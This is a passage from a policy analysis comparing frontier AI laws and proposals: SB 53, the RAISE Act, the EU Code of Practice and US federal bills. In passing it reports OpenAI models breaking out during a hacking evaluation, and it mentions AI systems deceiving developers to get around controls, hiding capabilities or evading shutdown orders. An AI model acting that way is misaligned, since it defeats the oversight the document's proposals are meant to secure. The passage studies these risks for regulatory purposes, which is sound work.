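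SB 53 omits much of SB 1047, including the safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, the shutdown requirement and penalties tied to the cost of computing, according to the law firm ZwillGen. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general write rules, but in the final version the Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Legislators will therefore probably need to pass a new law to change the 10^26 figure.

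### Holding a company to its own words

The most important change is that a company can now break the law by violating its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to use filters on any model above a certain threshold, releasing such a model without them is illegal.

SB 53 lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company can also choose what the framework contains. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, SB 53 had been in force for almost two months. The law did not prevent the change, because it had never required such a promise.

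Enforcing a company's own commitments also gives it a reason to keep them vague. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model unless an outside team has tried and failed to break its filters, while another says that it "may consider" further testing. If both release a model without the testing, only the first has clearly broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues had found plenty of this vague language before the law took effect. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a minimum level of detail, but SB 53 does not clearly give anyone the power to set one.

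### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law makes them disclose it, and legislators can use the disclosures to write better rules later.

Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen the system for evaluating models and assessing companies, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They treat several basic questions as unresolved, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Of these, the question of detail matters most for capability thresholds, because a framework can mention a threshold without being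 specific enough for anyone to tell when a model has crossed it.

The Hugging Face break-in helps explain the recommendation about incidents. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior. OpenAI's models injured nobody, and they broke out during an evaluation, although it was designed to test hacking rather than deception. A company could plausibly argue that it had nothing to report, even though a law meant to produce early evidence should cover an incident like this.

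Some of the authors helped design the approach they were assessing, which may be one reason they call SB 53 "a critical first step". Three contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law: one each to the state office that receives the reports, Anthropic and OpenAI. They have disclosed this, and most of their recommendations would make things harder for the companies.

In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what models can do or whether companies follow their own commitments. That is an exaggeration, given how much OpenAI published about Astra. But the groups also complained that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models, and SB 53 gives the public very little information about such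 incidents.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the rest close to SB 53. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has followed the same approach with its SB 315.

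The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose such a risk, but it bears the burden of proof, as it did in the first draft of SB 1047. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, which would cover at least some of the small, dangerous models that Newsom was worried about.

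Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Signing it is voluntary but gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply. Most of the leading American developers signed, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter comes closest to turning an if-then commitment into law. For each systemic risk, a company normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

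The company still chooses the tiers and the acceptance criteria, but a regulator can challenge them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, ask a company to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, unless they rebut the presumption, and of other models that the Commission designates |
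| Who sets the thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer, but the Commission can object |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
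| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 |

A company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could face a European fine of $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

The Code already seems to affect what companies assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks specified in the Code. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework had no separate category for manipulation or loss of control. The new document also has a section on "critical safety incidents", which is California's term, so OpenAI appears to be responding to both the Code and California's rules.

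Companies can comply on paper without much difficulty. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53, with example wording and blanks for companies to fill in. METR warned that the sample might not fully comply and said it did not believe the sample reduced risks "to acceptable levels". An earlier METR version included a method for deciding when risks become unacceptable. A regulator who checks only whether the required headings are present will learn little about whether the method is good.

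### How much of this is if-then law?

California and New York both require disclosure from large developers whatever their models can do, so a company whose models turn out to be harmless has to publish the same documents as one whose models can break into a browser. Neither state has passed a true if-then rule, which would name a dangerous capability, the evidence that a model has it, and the safeguards it requires.

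The idea had some influence. SB 53 requires companies to describe thresholds and the safeguards that follow from them, and penalises companies that don't do what they said they would. It is an if-then law in which each company chooses both the thresholds and the safeguards. This is close to what Transformer recommended in 2024.

Europe's version has more substance, because a company that has signed the Code may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. But officials have not defined the capability or the evidence needed to show it. The claim that lawmakers have adopted disclosure duties and hardly any true if-then rules is therefore accurate for the United States but slightly understates Europe's rules.

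Legislators had a decent reason to stop there, since nobody had agreed on how to measure the capabilities. But as a result, developers still mostly decide when safeguards are required, as they did in 2023.

### Congress and the power to block a model

In Congress, the dispute over who should set the rules involves pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

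The FRONTIER Act, a bill they produced the next month, would let the government intervene before harm occurs. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk using the same figures as SB 53, 50 people or $1 billion. According to the office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

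A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

These limits protect companies from an official who acts on a hunch, but they also make the power of little use when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, or when OpenAI first had the same doubt about Astra, the Secretary would have struggled to show that a catastrophe was imminent. A provisional order followed by a final one would also last at most 135 days without renewal, while the results of the main laboratory trial that included Opus 4 came nine months after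 the model's release. The Secretary would have needed two renewals, each with a new finding, to keep an order in place until then.

The bill would also produce more information. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the bill would shorten the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours, and would create a public register of large frontier developers. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the firms that assess AI companies are still independent of them.

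Another House bill bases its triggers on what a model does. According to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a model slowed or shut down after events such as an attempt to hide its capabilities or evade a shutdown order. Conduct that led to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage could also trigger the order. Officials would find this if-then rule easier to apply than a capability threshold, since an incident is easier to observe than an ability. But several of the triggers apply only after harm has occurred. An attempt to hide capabilities comes earlier, but OpenAI says it would probably not reliably catch Astra doing that.

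In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test every model whose developer crosses a compute threshold, before anyone can sell it (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that companies would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

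Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce the bill within days. Stan found that no text had appeared by September 14 and that the negotiators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. That is the central question about any threshold, and a power to block unsafe models settles little until someone decides who will test them.

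ARI and its allies asked the Senate to treat federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for regulating frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). They include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) replied that a federal law would help only if it replaced the state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

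The burden of differing state laws is probably modest so far, since New York copied much of California's law. Federal pre-emption would matter more if Congress replaced the state duties with something weaker, or abolished them before any replacement was working.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders could hardly use the framework to judge whether a model needed safeguards.

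### What the companies want from government

The leading companies now ask for more government involvement than most of them did in 2024. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares plans from the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three want independent testers to evaluate frontier models before release. They also want a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. The rules would cover only the most powerful models. The three leaders differ over how much power the federal government should have.

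Anthropic has changed its position the most. In California in 2024, it opposed most enforcement before harm had occurred. In June 2026, it asked for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments, with fines tied to a company's global revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the agency he has in mind to the one that regulates aviation.

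Anthropic had said in 2024 that detailed rules might make sense within a few years, so the request is less of a reversal than it looks. It also fits Anthropic's later argument for industry-wide safeguards. Critics who think Anthropic used its rivals as an excuse to drop its promise to pause can at least hold it to this request.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further, outlining legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for frontier development as a whole. The speed limits would need a trigger, and Anthropic's experience suggests that setting one will be the hardest part. Even with access to internal data, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration, so a legal limit set at twofold acceleration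 would lead to disputes over which estimate to use.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint from June 2026, OpenAI warned of early signs that AI was speeding up its own development. The company proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn state laws from California, New York and Illinois into a national framework that would replace them. In October, OpenAI added that governments should strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment.

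The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, gives the best reply to the June plan. It points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even cyber and weapons capabilities. OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, develop them later with the companies it would be evaluating. The institute's main worry is that the country might for a time have neither working state laws nor a working federal system, because Congress can override state laws in a day but building the tests and training the assessors will take years.

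That criticism applies to any plan that relies on official tests, not only OpenAI's. The gap is dangerous only when a plan pre-empts state laws before the federal tests are ready, so the simplest answer would be to keep the state laws until then.

In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of "frontier-defining models" before release. A model would be tested because it was at the frontier, even if officials had no evidence that it was dangerous. This avoids much of the trouble with capability thresholds, because the government tests the model to find out what it can do. The results would then determine which safeguards or limits applied.

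Microsoft also wants limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as systems become more capable and work with less human direction. If other abilities became too dangerous to leave to private decisions, governments could first require information and tests, and eventually restrict access to computing power. Companies would contribute expertise, but governments would keep authority over requirements and important decisions. Microsoft has a large cloud business and builds its own models, so it would be among the companies advising governments on their own regulation.

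Sexton (2026) makes a similar case in *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way. He argues that the United States already vets many products that could affect people's health and safety. He concedes that catastrophic harm from AI is still theoretical, but says the capabilities are real. Londono and other sceptics of regulation could reply that drug regulators know what a successful trial looks like, but that AI has no comparable standard.

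### Official hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal for federal hazard levels, names no author or sponsoring organisation, so its political support is hard to judge. The national standards institute, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly write the scale and test it against real incidents. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This would be a true if-then rule, with the government setting both the hazard levels and the safeguards they trigger.

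The embedded examiners would have full access to models and facilities, and would check during a model's development whether the safeguards matched the risk. The proposal bases this on the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

Its penalties are less clear. They appear in a part about military and intelligence AI, where companies could be liable for hiding serious risks or recklessly ignoring warnings. It is uncertain what would happen if an examiner found that a civilian model needed stronger safeguards and the company disagreed.

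| Proposal | What would trigger action | What would follow | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | A temporary suspension or restriction | Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review |
| House "kill switch" bill | Concealment, loss of control, or serious harm | Slowing or shutting down the model | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Training above a compute threshold | Government tests before release | Department of Energy |
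| Anthropic, June 2026 | A dangerous model | A block on deployment | A federal agency |
| Microsoft | A model at the frontier, then its test results | Tests, then graduated limits | Government |
| Official hazard levels | The model's level on a federal scale | Safeguards set for that level | Federal agencies and embedded examiners |

The comparison with nuclear and biological hazards has a weakness, because better software can make an existing AI model far more dangerous. The model's abilities depend on its tools and further training, and the harm it can do depends on the defences against it. Officials can classify a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, and better software does not usually make a known virus far more dangerous. Agencies would have to reassess AI models constantly, while biosafety officials can leave most pathogens in the same risk category.

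Fixed tests would also go out of date quickly, as Google DeepMind's first cyber challenges did, so a scale that specified particular tests could be nearly useless soon after publication. A scale would last longer if it described the dangerous ability and how confident examiners must be that a model lacks it, but the examiners would then need the skill to choose the tests themselves.

An August plan from ARI (2026) may offer a sensible compromise. The government would set binding standards for developers' frameworks, drawing on industry practice, its own analysis and independent experts, and would revise them periodically. Companies would still write the frameworks, but government examiners would check that they met the standards. Private verifiers would help only once their market was strong enough to resist capture by the companies they assess.

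This would address the worst feature of SB 53, which is that a company can protect itself by promising little. It would not settle what counts as enough evidence. An examiner who received the results for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 would have had the same small planning trial as Anthropic, with its very large margin of error. But the examiner would have had less reason to hope that the model was safe, and could have applied the same standard to Anthropic's competitors.
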